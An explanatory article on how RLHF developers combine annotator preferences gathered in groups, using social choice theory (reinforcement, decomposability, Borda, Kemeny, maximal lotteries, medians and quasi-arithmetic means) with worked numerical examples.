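# Combining human preferences in AI training when feedback is gathered within groups

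## What does it mean to gather feedback in groups and then combine it?

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgments. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, many thousands of times. These people are usually divided into groups. They work for different contractors, write in different languages, or sit on small panels that label an item together. Someone then has to combine the groups' judgments into one training signal. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become a collective decision, provides most of the tools for studying whether combining them this way changes the result.

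An annotator is anyone whose judgment of a model's outputs, or of principles for a model, is used to train it. In a simple example, nine annotators work in three groups of three, and all nine read the same prompt and the same two responses, A and B.

| Group | Prefer A | Prefer B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| All nine | 4 | 5 | B |

If nine people vote in three groups of three, A can win two groups by 2 to 1 and lose the third by 3 to 0. Most groups then choose A, although five of the nine people choose B. Weighting the groups by headcount does not help, because they are the same size. A group that reports only its winner leaves out the size of its majority. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the groups have margins of +1, +1 and −3, which add up to −1, so B wins. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field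 Voters* (2021) studies the same arrangement in politics, where each member state of a union sends a representative to a council to vote as the state's majority did. It compares the council's vote with a hypothetical referendum of the whole population.

### How feedback trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

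The raw material is the comparison: one annotator's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model is a function that gives each response a score, and since nobody observes these scores directly, developers need an assumption that ties them to the choices people make. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores, it puts the chance that an annotator prefers A to B at

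P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The result depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

Training reverses this calculation by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the example, B won five of nine comparisons, and the score gap that gives a probability of 5/9 is the natural logarithm of 5/4, about 0.22 in B's favour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared standard. When people actually want different things, fitting the reward model settles the conflict between them, so choosing a fitting method is in effect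 choosing a voting rule.

The last step changes the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers train the policy to favour responses with high scores and penalise it for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues work out, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. They warn that a large β can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour.

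The nine annotators show how large. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β is 10. With all nine votes in the data, B ends up (5/4)¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as likely as A, so the model answers B about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the developer keeps only each group's majority and trains on three labels, A, A and B. The gap becomes the logarithm of 2 in A's favour, the ratio becomes 2¹⁰, and the model answers A 99.9 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the reward model can score the two responses freely. A real one has to score millions of others with the same parameters.)

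### Where the groups come from

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, distinguish groups formed *ex ante*, before anyone gives feedback, from groups formed *ex post*, out of the feedback itself. Their example of *ex ante* groups is countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited by country, surveying 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, and released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. *Ex post* groups usually come from clustering, in which an analyst sorts people by how similarly they answered. A different clustering method may group the same people differently.

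Annotators hired through the same contractor also form a group, though nobody intends that group to represent anything. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 items and more than 6,400 annotators. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding answers, and a firm named Translated did so for answers in languages other than English. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The final scores cluster around −2 and +2 in all three of Scale AI's portions, but around 0 in Translated's. Wang and colleagues suggest that one firm may have trained its annotators to give stronger ratings, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier and so produced responses closer in quality. The coding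 prompts came from the same collection and still received strong ratings, which slightly favors the first explanation. If it is right, any method of combining preferences that counts their strength gives extra weight to the contractor whose annotators rate more strongly.

A panel is a much smaller group, a handful of people who judge the same item and whose answers the developer combines into a single label. HelpSteer3 used three to five annotators per item, but most datasets have fewer. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments of every response, but in one dataset they used, most comparisons had a single labeler.

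Groups also form when developers collect feedback at different times. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes RLHF as a loop of collecting data, fitting the reward model and improving the policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts offline RLHF, which uses a fixed dataset, with online RLHF, in which developers gather more comparisons during training. In online RLHF, people who label at different times form separate groups, and later groups often judge responses from a model that earlier groups' answers have already changed.

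### What a group can pass on

The least a group can report is which option won. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent training efforts keep only this from each panel, replacing the votes on each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A 2–1 split and a 3–0 agreement then produce the same label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites evidence of the resulting problem, which is that training rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether people largely agreed on it or were divided.

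When there are more than two responses, a group can submit a ranking of them. Conitzer and colleagues propose that each member of a jury rank the responses to a prompt, and that a voting rule merge these rankings into one before anything reaches the reward model. In the basic version of RLHF that they start from, a single evaluator supplies the ranking.

Scores record some strength of feeling, but the result depends on how they are combined. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the item if even those differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. They did not train the reward model on items that scored 0. Suppose the nine annotators had used this scale and all felt only a slight preference. Groups 1 and 2 would each average −1/3, which rounds to 0, so both would be excluded. Group 3 would average +1.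 The only remaining label would favour B, whereas majority labels from the same groups favoured A.

A table of counts holds more information than any of these. It records how many members of a group preferred each response in every pair, and adding up the groups' tables gives the table for everyone. Shares can be combined too, as long as each group's headcount is reported with them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes the preferences of a whole population as a weighted sum of its groups' preferences. In the example, each group has a weight of one third, so A's overall share is a third of 2/3, plus a third of 2/3, plus a third of 0, which is 4/9, matching the direct count. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey need only such pairwise shares as input.

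Finally, a group can provide a trained model. Conitzer and colleagues imagine each country building a system from its own citizens' feedback, in which case the systems don't need to be merged. Separately fitted models can also be combined. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions Median-of-MLEs, which, as its name indicates, takes a median across several maximum-likelihood fits. It is meant to give people little incentive to misreport their preferences.

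If the developer instead averages the groups' fitted scores, which seems just as natural, a technical setting that nobody chose with fairness in mind can decide the winner. In the example of the nine annotators, Groups 1 and 2 each produce a gap of 0.69 in favour of A. Group 3 unanimously chose B, and a larger gap always makes unanimous choices more probable, so its best-fitting gap is infinite and the developer has to cap it. The average of the three gaps favours A if the cap is 1 and B if the cap is 2.

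### Two questions about merging

Direct aggregation, or pooling, applies one rule to the judgments of all annotators at once. Two-stage aggregation summarises each group's judgments first and then combines the summaries. The two methods are easiest to compare when the groups form a partition, meaning that each annotator belongs to exactly one group. If a developer groups people by country and also by language, the groups do not form a partition, because each person belongs to one country group and one language group.

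The direct result is a benchmark, but it can be a poor one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors applies a hidden aggregation rule to the wrong people. If group 3 had accidentally been recruited three times over, a developer might have good reason to prefer the count by groups. Still, anyone who departs from the direct result should know that they are doing so.

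One question is whether all the annotators together reach the same result when every group reaches it separately. Voting theorists use the term reinforcement for the requirement that they do. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, state it for two electorates: if a voting rule returns the same winner for each, it should return that winner for their union. Some rules can return several tied results, and for these *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) distinguishes a weaker version from a stronger one. Under the weaker version, the rule must choose for the union every result it chooses for both electorates. Under the stronger version, it must also choose no other results for the union.

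Majority voting between two responses passes this test. If A leads in every group, its margins are all positive, so their sum is positive and A also leads overall. The example of the nine annotators doesn't contradict this, because their groups did not agree.

A procedure is decomposable if merging the group results always reproduces the direct result, even when the groups disagree. Mori (2026) defines an exact form of this property, called representative consistency, in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*. It requires that, for any partition into groups, the outcome stays the same if we apply the rule inside each group, replace every member's ballot with the group's result, and apply the rule again to the new ballots. For the nine annotators, the replacement turns four votes for A into six, so A wins 6–3 where B had won 5–4. Majority voting therefore fails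 decomposability, although it satisfies reinforcement.

Decomposability is a stronger condition than reinforcement. If every group reports A, the replaced ballots are all for A, and any sensible rule will then choose A, so a sensible decomposable rule also satisfies reinforcement. Decomposability also prevents whoever draws the groups from changing the result. Counting by groups allows this. If the same nine people are regrouped so that two groups split 2–1 for B and one splits 2–1 for A, B wins. In an election this would be gerrymandering, and Mori proves that no method of merging full rankings of four or more options can rule it out while meeting a few ordinary democratic conditions. In AI training, whoever picks the clustering method or divides the work among contractors has the same power, and probably doesn't notice.

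Both questions must be adapted for a reward model, because it scores every possible response, including those no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, restate reinforcement with a margin. If the scores fitted to every sufficiently large subset of people put one response above another by more than some amount ε, the scores fitted to everyone should do so too. Read literally, this condition always holds, because the whole population is one of its own large subsets, so it becomes a real test only when someone specifies the groups.

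Dai and Fleisig call reinforcement "consistency", as much of the voting literature does, but that word has several other meanings. In statistics, a consistent method is one whose estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, a property unrelated to groups. Within voting theory, *Settling the Score* (2023) lists three logically unrelated properties under consistency, including reinforcement, and cloning-consistency concerns near-duplicate options. A Condorcet-consistent rule always elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each other option in a majority vote, whenever one exists. Brandt and colleagues cite a 1978 proof that no such rule satisfies reinforcement when there are three or more candidates and enough voters. "Reinforcement" is the safer term, though it is unrelated to the term in reinforcement learning, where it means reward.

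## Which voting rules give the same answer in parts and as a whole?

When annotators choose between two responses, a response that wins in every group also wins overall. Now suppose there are three or more responses to a prompt, and every annotator ranks them all from best to worst, as on the juries that Conitzer and colleagues propose. Under some voting rules, a response that wins in every group still always wins overall, but under others it can lose.

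The systematic study of voting rules began in eighteenth-century France, and Young and Levenglick trace two lasting schools of thought to that work in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977). In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each voter's last choice 0 points, the next-to-last 1 point, and so on up the ranking, with the win going to the option with the most points. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed that an option win if it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The two approaches behave very differently when groups merge.

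### Rules that add up points

Borda's method is a scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking, adds up each option's points, and elects the option with the highest total. Plurality voting is another scoring rule. It gives one point for first place and none for any other.

Under a scoring rule, a ballot gives an option the same points whichever group it is counted in, so an option's overall total is the sum of its group totals. If A has at least as many points as B in every group, it has at least as many overall, and if A is strictly ahead in at least one group, it is strictly ahead overall. So whenever some option wins in every group, the winners of the merged electorate are exactly the options that won in every group. Scoring rules therefore satisfy the stronger version of reinforcement. The same argument works for any two options, including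 two losers, and *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) states the condition for pairs, requiring that if two electorates both rank A above B, their union does too.

In the 1970s John Smith and Peyton Young proved that adding points is essentially the only way to get this property. In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, Smith (1973) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a procedure to be what he called a point system. He called procedures that respect agreement between electorates "separable", and showed that any separable procedure that treats the options alike is a generalised point system. It is an ordinary point system if it also meets a condition he called Archimedean.

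Young's 1975 theorem covers rules that return winners. As Brandt and colleagues state it, the rule must ignore who cast which ballot (anonymity) and what the options are called (neutrality). The supply of potential voters must be infinite, so the rule must give an answer for electorates of every size. The rule must also be continuous, meaning that if we copy one group of voters enough times, a fixed set of other voters can at most break ties among that group's winners. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) identifies this with Smith's Archimedean condition. Under these conditions, a rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule.

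Without continuity, Young's theorem also admits composite scoring rules, which use a second set of points to break ties left by the first. For example, plurality could use Borda points to break ties. If four voters rank A > B > C, A > C > B, B > A > C and B > A > C, then A and B have two first places each, and A wins the tie-break by 6 Borda points to 5. If we copy these four voters a million times and add one person who ranks B first, B wins by a single first place, so one voter changes the result for four million others. A composite rule differs from an ordinary scoring rule only when totals are tied, so continuity is a mild condition in practice.

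Young's theorem allows scoring rules that give lower scores to higher positions, as *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) points out, so a rule that elects the option ranked last by the most voters also satisfies reinforcement. Two further conditions from Young's 1974 paper single out Borda's method. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* lists them as faithfulness, under which the result for a single voter is that voter's own ranking, and cancellation, under which all options tie if every pairwise vote is tied. Plurality fails cancellation. For example, if one voter ranks A > B > C and another C > B > A, every pairwise vote is 1–1, but plurality gives A and C a point each and B nothing. Borda's method gives all three options 2 points. It is also the scoring rule closest to current practice, because ordinary Bradley-Terry training can rank responses by their Borda scores.

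### What is lost when groups report only a result

Under a scoring rule, an option that wins in every group also wins overall. When groups disagree, the outcome depends on what each group reports. Suppose ten annotators work in two groups of five, and a developer counts their rankings by Borda's method.

| | Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 × A > C > B, 2 × C > A > B | 8 | 0 | 7 |
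| Group 2 | 3 × B > C > A, 2 × C > B > A | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| All ten | | 8 | 8 | 14 |

Every annotator ranks C first or second, and C wins easily when the developer counts all ten ballots together. But C narrowly loses in both groups. If each group reports only its winner, the developer receives one vote for A, one for B and none for C. If each group reports its full ranking, the developer receives A > C > B and B > C > A. Borda's method gives each option 2 points from these rankings, so all three tie.

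Plurality has the same problem. C wins among all ten annotators with four first places to three each for A and B, but C loses Group 1 to A and Group 2 to B, both by 3 to 2.

This example doesn't violate reinforcement, because the groups didn't agree on a winner. But it means that scoring rules are not decomposable when groups report only winners or rankings, since neither shows that in Group 1, C was one point behind A and seven points ahead of B. If the groups report their point totals instead, the developer can add them and get exactly the direct result. Each group then reports one number per option, which is hardly more information than a ranking.

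### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting also starts from rankings but counts them in rounds. Each round eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and each of its ballots goes to that voter's next choice. In this example, 23 voters in two groups, one of 10 and one of 13, rank three options.

| Ranking | Group of 10 | Group of 13 | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
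| B > A > C | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C > B > A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C > A > B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the group of 10, A has four first-choice votes, B has two and C has four. B drops out, both of its ballots go to A, and A beats C by 6 to 4.

In the group of 13, A has four first choices, B has six and C has three. C drops out, its three ballots go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6.

Among all 23 voters, A and B each have eight first choices and C has seven, so C drops out. Four of C's ballots go to B and three to A. B wins by 12 to 11, although A won in both groups.

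The reversal happens because the two groups eliminated different options. In the group of 10, the four voters who ranked C > B > A never got to use their second choice, because C stayed in until the end. Once the groups merge, C goes out first and those four ballots transfer to B, which wins. If both groups had eliminated the options in the same order, the merged electorate would have done so too, because an option with the fewest votes in each group has the fewest overall. Smith studied systems that eliminate options in rounds using points and found that they are not separable in general.

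### Rules that elect the majority's choice

A runoff can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Many people regard that as a serious fault, and theorists have designed dozens of rules that never do this. Brandt and colleagues give a short nine-voter proof, which they credit to Keyvan Kardel, that all these Condorcet-consistent rules violate reinforcement.

Start with six voters. Two rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. A beats B by 4 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 2, so the majorities run in a circle and there is no Condorcet winner. The rule still has to choose something. Suppose it chooses A, perhaps tied with others. (If it chooses only B or C, we can rename the options and the proof goes through in the same way.)

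Of three other voters, two rank A > C > B and one ranks C > A > B. A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so any Condorcet-consistent rule must elect A here.

A has won in both groups, so reinforcement requires it to win among all nine voters. But when we add the votes, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4. C is therefore the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect C alone, so no rule can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet condition.

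Borda's method resolves the conflict the other way. Each option gets 6 points from the six voters in the circle, so their ballots cancel out and the remaining three voters decide. The final totals are 11 for A, 10 for C and 6 for B. A still wins, but five of the nine voters prefer C to A. By Young's theorem, any rule that meets his conditions and satisfies reinforcement is a scoring rule, and every scoring rule sometimes fails to make the Condorcet winner the sole winner. For example, suppose two of five voters rank A > B > C and the other three rank B > A > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, one each. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them equal points.

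The conflict arises even with few voters. Young and Levenglick's proof used 13, and Brandt and colleagues reduced this to eight with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. For up to seven voters, they found a rule that satisfies both requirements, but it breaks ties with an elaborate table of points that favours some options over others. If the rule must treat all voters equally and all options equally, the conflict already appears with five voters, the size of the larger HelpSteer3 panels.

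An option that is the Condorcet winner in both groups is also the Condorcet winner overall, so two groups can choose the same option and the combined group a different one only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite simulations with 15 voters, based on a model of preferences common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with 50. The problem is probably rare for a panel that ranks three or four responses. It deserves more attention when there are many options, as when people choose among dozens of proposed principles for a model.

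### Agreeing on a ranking

Young and Levenglick found that Condorcet's principle is compatible with reinforcement if the rule returns a full ranking and the groups agree on all of it. John Kemeny, who wanted to find a consensus among experts, devised the rule that achieves this. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots, or equivalently disagrees with the fewest.

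Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that treats the options alike, satisfies reinforcement for rankings and meets a version of Condorcet's principle. Under that version, the final ranking can't place an option directly above one that a majority prefers to it. If the vote between two neighbouring options is tied, both orders must be equally acceptable.

When groups agree on a ranking, the theorem guarantees that combining them preserves it, but it makes no such guarantee when they agree only on the winner. Suppose that in a group of 16, seven people rank A > B > C, six rank B > C > A and three rank C > A > B, while in a group of 22, eight rank A > C > B, seven rank B > A > C and seven rank C > B > A. The table shows how many pairwise preferences each possible ranking agrees with.

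| Possible ranking | Group of 16 | Group of 22 | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | **30** | 30 | 60 |
| A > C > B | 20 | **38** | 58 |
| B > A > C | 26 | 36 | **62** |
| B > C > A | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| C > A > B | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| C > B > A | 18 | 36 | 54 |

Both groups put A first, but together they put B first. B is the Condorcet winner among all 38 voters, beating each rival 20 to 18.

The scores in every row add up, so if both groups had chosen the same row, that row would also have won overall. But two rows put A first, and the groups chose different ones because they disagree about the order of B and C. The best rankings with A on top score 30 in one group and 38 in the other, for a sum of 68. The merged electorate has to settle on one ranking, and its highest score with A on top is only 60. Rankings with B on top lose much less. Their best scores in the separate groups are 28 and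 36, which add up to 64, and B > A > C scores 62 in the merged electorate, more than either ranking with A on top.

The same reasoning covers any rule that minimises a sum over voters. Let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the total costs of an output x to the members of the two groups, so that its cost to everyone is C₁(x) + C₂(x). For the Kemeny rule, x is a ranking and the cost is the number of disagreements. If some x* has the lowest possible cost in both groups, it also has the lowest possible sum, so it wins overall. Another output can match that sum only if it ties with x* in each group.

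This argument applies to the output as a whole. It doesn't guarantee that the combined output will keep a single feature the groups agree on, such as which option comes first, because the groups may reach their lowest costs at different outputs that share that feature. When a scoring rule returns a winner, the output is one option, so agreement on the winner is agreement on the whole output. Zwicker, in *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations*, argues that plurality, approval voting and the Kemeny rule are in a sense the same rule. Each scores every possible outcome by adding up its similarity to each ballot, and they differ in the kinds of ballots and outcomes they allow.

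A developer can change how disagreements are counted without losing this protection. Kemeny also considered squaring each voter's number of disagreements before adding, which gives a kind of mean ranking, whereas his usual rule gives a median. Young and Levenglick preferred the median because the mean can violate Condorcet's principle. But *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) notes that all ranking scoring functions, which are rules that add up scores in this way, satisfy reinforcement and continuity, so the squared rule also preserves an agreed ranking. The paper also reports a 2009 conjecture that neutrality, reinforcement and continuity characterise this class of rules, which would be a ranking counterpart of Young's theorem.

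### Choosing a lottery

Another way to combine Condorcet's principle with reinforcement is to let the rule return a lottery, a probability distribution over the options. This is less strange for a language model than for a parliament, since a policy already gives each response a probability. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but they think people may accept them for choices a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. A language model is closer to the lunch example when it answers similar prompts many times a day.

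Write M(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Let p be a lottery that gives option x the probability p(x). It is a maximal lottery if, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0.

In words, if we draw an option from p and put it to a vote against any fixed rival, its average margin is never negative. Peter Fishburn proposed the rule in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists because it is the best way to play a certain two-player game, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a solution. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1. For the six voters whose majorities ran in a circle, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Against A, for instance, B has a margin of −2 and C a margin of +2, which average to zero. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to training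 on reward scores, is designed to find a lottery of this kind.

Maximal lotteries preserve agreement for the same reason that scoring rules do. Suppose two groups have margins M₁ and M₂, and the same lottery p is maximal for both. Each person belongs to one group, so the margins in the merged electorate are M₁ + M₂. For every option y,

Σₓ p(x) · (M₁(x, y) + M₂(x, y)) = Σₓ p(x) · M₁(x, y) + Σₓ p(x) · M₂(x, y) ≥ 0,

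because neither term on the right is negative. So p is also maximal for the merged electorate.

This is the weaker version of reinforcement, because the union may have other maximal lotteries. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and another three have the reverse rankings. In each group, the only maximal lottery picks each option with probability one third. When the groups merge, all the margins are zero and every lottery is maximal, including one that always picks A. Such ties are unusual, and with an odd number of voters there is always exactly one maximal lottery.

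Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both this kind of reinforcement and composition-consistency, a condition on how to treat near-copies. Suppose a rule gives A and B half the probability each, and then someone adds B′, which every voter ranks right next to B. Composition-consistency requires A to keep its half, and B and B′ to divide the other half in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. No rule that only names winners, without assigning probabilities, can satisfy both conditions. Composition-consistency matters for language models because they often produce several versions of the same answer.

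The theorem also requires the rule to respond continuously to changes in the electorate, rarely return more than one lottery, and follow the voter's preference when there is one voter and two options. There must be infinitely many possible options. The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* extends it to finite numbers of voters. If we replace every margin by its cube before computing the lottery, the rule still treats near-copies the same way. But with more than three options, a lottery that the rule returns for each of two groups may not be one it returns for the groups combined, because the cube of a sum is not the sum of the cubes.

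All of this concerns groups that arrive at the same lottery. If their lotteries differ, the merged result can be far from both. In the nine-voter example, the group of six has a maximal lottery that gives each option a probability of one third, and the group of three gives A probability 1. All nine voters together give C probability 1. No weighted average of the two groups' lotteries could give that result, because C has probability one third in the first group and zero in the second. With only two options, the maximal lottery is the majority's choice, so lotteries don't remove the conflict in the earlier example of nine annotators, where A won two of the three groups and B won the pooled vote.

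Another lottery rule, random dictatorship, does combine by averaging. It picks one voter at random and takes that person's first choice. Each option's probability is its share of first places, so weighting the groups' lotteries by headcount always gives the lottery for everyone, even when the groups disagree. In the nine-voter example, the group of six gives each option a third, and the group of three gives A two thirds and C one third. The weighted average is 4/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 3/9 for C, which matches the first places among all nine. But random dictatorship uses only the first choice on each ballot, and it gives some probability to any option that even one person ranks first, however strongly everyone else objects. The maximal lottery for all annotators can't be computed from the groups' maximal lotteries, so a developer who wants it needs each group's table of margins, which can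 be added up.

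## When does combining group ratings equal rating by everyone?

Annotators can also rate each response on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 10. Ratings show how much better one response is than another, which a ranking leaves out. A developer can average the ratings within each group and then average the group results. Whether this matches the average of everyone's ratings depends on the kind of average and on how much weight each group gets.

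### Group sizes

Suppose 100 annotators in two groups rate two responses, and the members of each group agree.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 90 | 4 | 5 |
| Group of 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean of all 100 ratings | 4.5 | 5 |
| Mean of the two group means | 6.5 | 5 |

B wins if the developer averages all the ratings at once, but A wins if the developer averages the two group means, because ten people then have as much influence as ninety. Weighting the groups by size gives the same average as pooling all the ratings, which is here 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. This works however people are divided into groups, because a group's mean multiplied by its size is the sum of its ratings, and the group sums add up to the overall sum. Each group therefore has to report both its mean rating for each response and how many people rated it.

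Weighting the groups equally is the same as averaging everyone's ratings directly, but with members of smaller groups counting for more. In the example, each member of the large group has a weight of 1/180 and each member of the small group has a weight of 1/20, nine times as much.

If the groups agree, the choice of weights can't change the winner. When A has the higher mean in every group, A also has the higher weighted mean for any positive weights, so both methods satisfy reinforcement. (The weights do have to be the same for A and B. If the people who rated A are split between the groups differently from the people who rated B, the pooled means can contradict every group.)

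### Medians

A developer who worries about careless annotators may prefer the median, since a single stray 0 or 10 hardly moves it. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, also recommends the median, or another method that only compares values, when the scale is ordinal, meaning that the order of the numbers matters but the differences between them do not. His example is an air-quality index from 1 to 5, which would work just as well with the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. Annotators' ratings may well be ordinal too, since the step from 1 to 2 on the HelpSteer3 scale may not mean as much as the step from 2 to 3.

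The median of group medians can differ from the median of all the ratings. Suppose three groups give response A the ratings {1, 6, 7}, {1, 6, 7} and {1, 1, 1}. The group medians are 6, 6 and 1, and their median is 6. But five of the nine annotators gave A a 1, so the pooled median is 1. If everyone rates response B at 3, A beats B by the median of medians but loses by the pooled median. Weighting the groups by size doesn't change this, because they are all the same size.

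Medians can even overturn a result on which all the groups agree.

| | Ratings of A | Median of A | Ratings of B | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 9 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 2, 10, 10 | 10 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 |
| All six | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 | 2 | 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

A has the higher median in both groups, but B has the higher median overall, 9 to 2. Choosing the response with the higher median therefore violates reinforcement, whereas choosing by the mean satisfies it. A developer who wants the pooled median should ask each group how many people gave each rating, add up the counts, and take the median of the combined ratings.

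### Which averages can be merged?

In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently worked out which averages let a group's mean stand in for its members' ratings. Their condition was that replacing every rating in a group with the group's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. Marichal calls this decomposability, and Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, call it the replacement axiom. Mori applies the same test to elections, with ballots instead of ratings. Because the group's mean appears once for each member, the condition weights each group by its size.

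The theorem, as Marichal states it, covers averages that meet this condition and four others. The average must be symmetric, so that the order of the ratings doesn't matter, and continuous, so that a tiny change in a rating never causes a jump. It must be strictly increasing, which means that raising any one rating raises the result. And it must be idempotent, so that if everyone gives the same rating, that rating is the result. An average meets all five conditions if and only if it has the form

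M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹( (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n )

for some continuous function f that always increases or always decreases. In words, we convert the ratings to another scale, take the ordinary mean there, and convert back. With f(x) = x this is the ordinary mean, with f(x) = log x the geometric mean, and with f(x) = 1/x the harmonic mean. For the ratings 2 and 8 these give 5, 4 and 3.2. All of them merge exactly under size weights.

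Averages of this form merge because replacing every rating in a group with the group's mean doesn't change the sum of f over the group's ratings. If the group has k people and mean m, that sum is k · f(m) both before and after the replacement, so the overall mean doesn't change either.

It is harder to show that no other average qualifies. We start with groups whose members all give either the lowest or the highest rating on the scale, and label each group's mean with the share of members who gave the highest. If half of them did, the label is 1/2, whatever the mean is. To average several labelled ratings, we can use the replacement axiom to swap each one for a group of lowest and highest ratings, then copy members until the groups are equally large. When we merge these groups, the share of highest ratings is the ordinary average of the groups' shares. The label of the mean is therefore the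 ordinary average of the labels, and f is the function that converts ratings to labels. Kiss and Shulman also build f from the two ends of the scale, and prove that the labelled ratings leave no gaps.

*Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions* (Marichal and Teheux, 2014) later showed that idempotence follows from the other four conditions. Kiss and Shulman showed that continuity is also unnecessary, as long as the result always lies between the lowest and highest rating. A developer who wants every rating to count and wants groups to be replaceable by their means is therefore choosing an f, even if only implicitly.

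No such f exists for the median. Raising the 7 in {1, 6, 7} to 10 leaves the median at 6, so the median isn't strictly increasing, and the example above with nine annotators shows that it also fails replacement.

### The α rule

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose fitting a separate reward function for each annotator and then combining the scores. If r₁, …, r_N are the scores that the N annotators' reward functions give a response, the combined score is

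(1/α) · log( (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N ).

The developer chooses α. At α = 0, the formula is defined as the ordinary mean. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and as α grows, it approaches the highest. A negative α therefore gives extra weight to the people who like a response least.

Marichal lists this formula as the exponential mean, with f(x) = exp(αx), so by the Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem, weighting group results by group size gives the same result as combining everyone's scores directly. We can check this with α = −1 and three annotators. Two form a group and give scores of 0 and 2, and the third is alone and gives a 4. The exponentials of 0, −2 and −4 are 1, 0.135 and 0.018. Their mean is 0.385, and the combined score is minus the logarithm of that, 0.956. The exponentials in the group of two average 0.568, so weighting by size gives (2 ×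 0.568 + 0.018)/3, which is also 0.385. Weighting the pair and the single annotator equally gives (0.568 + 0.018)/2 = 0.293, which raises the combined score to 1.228.

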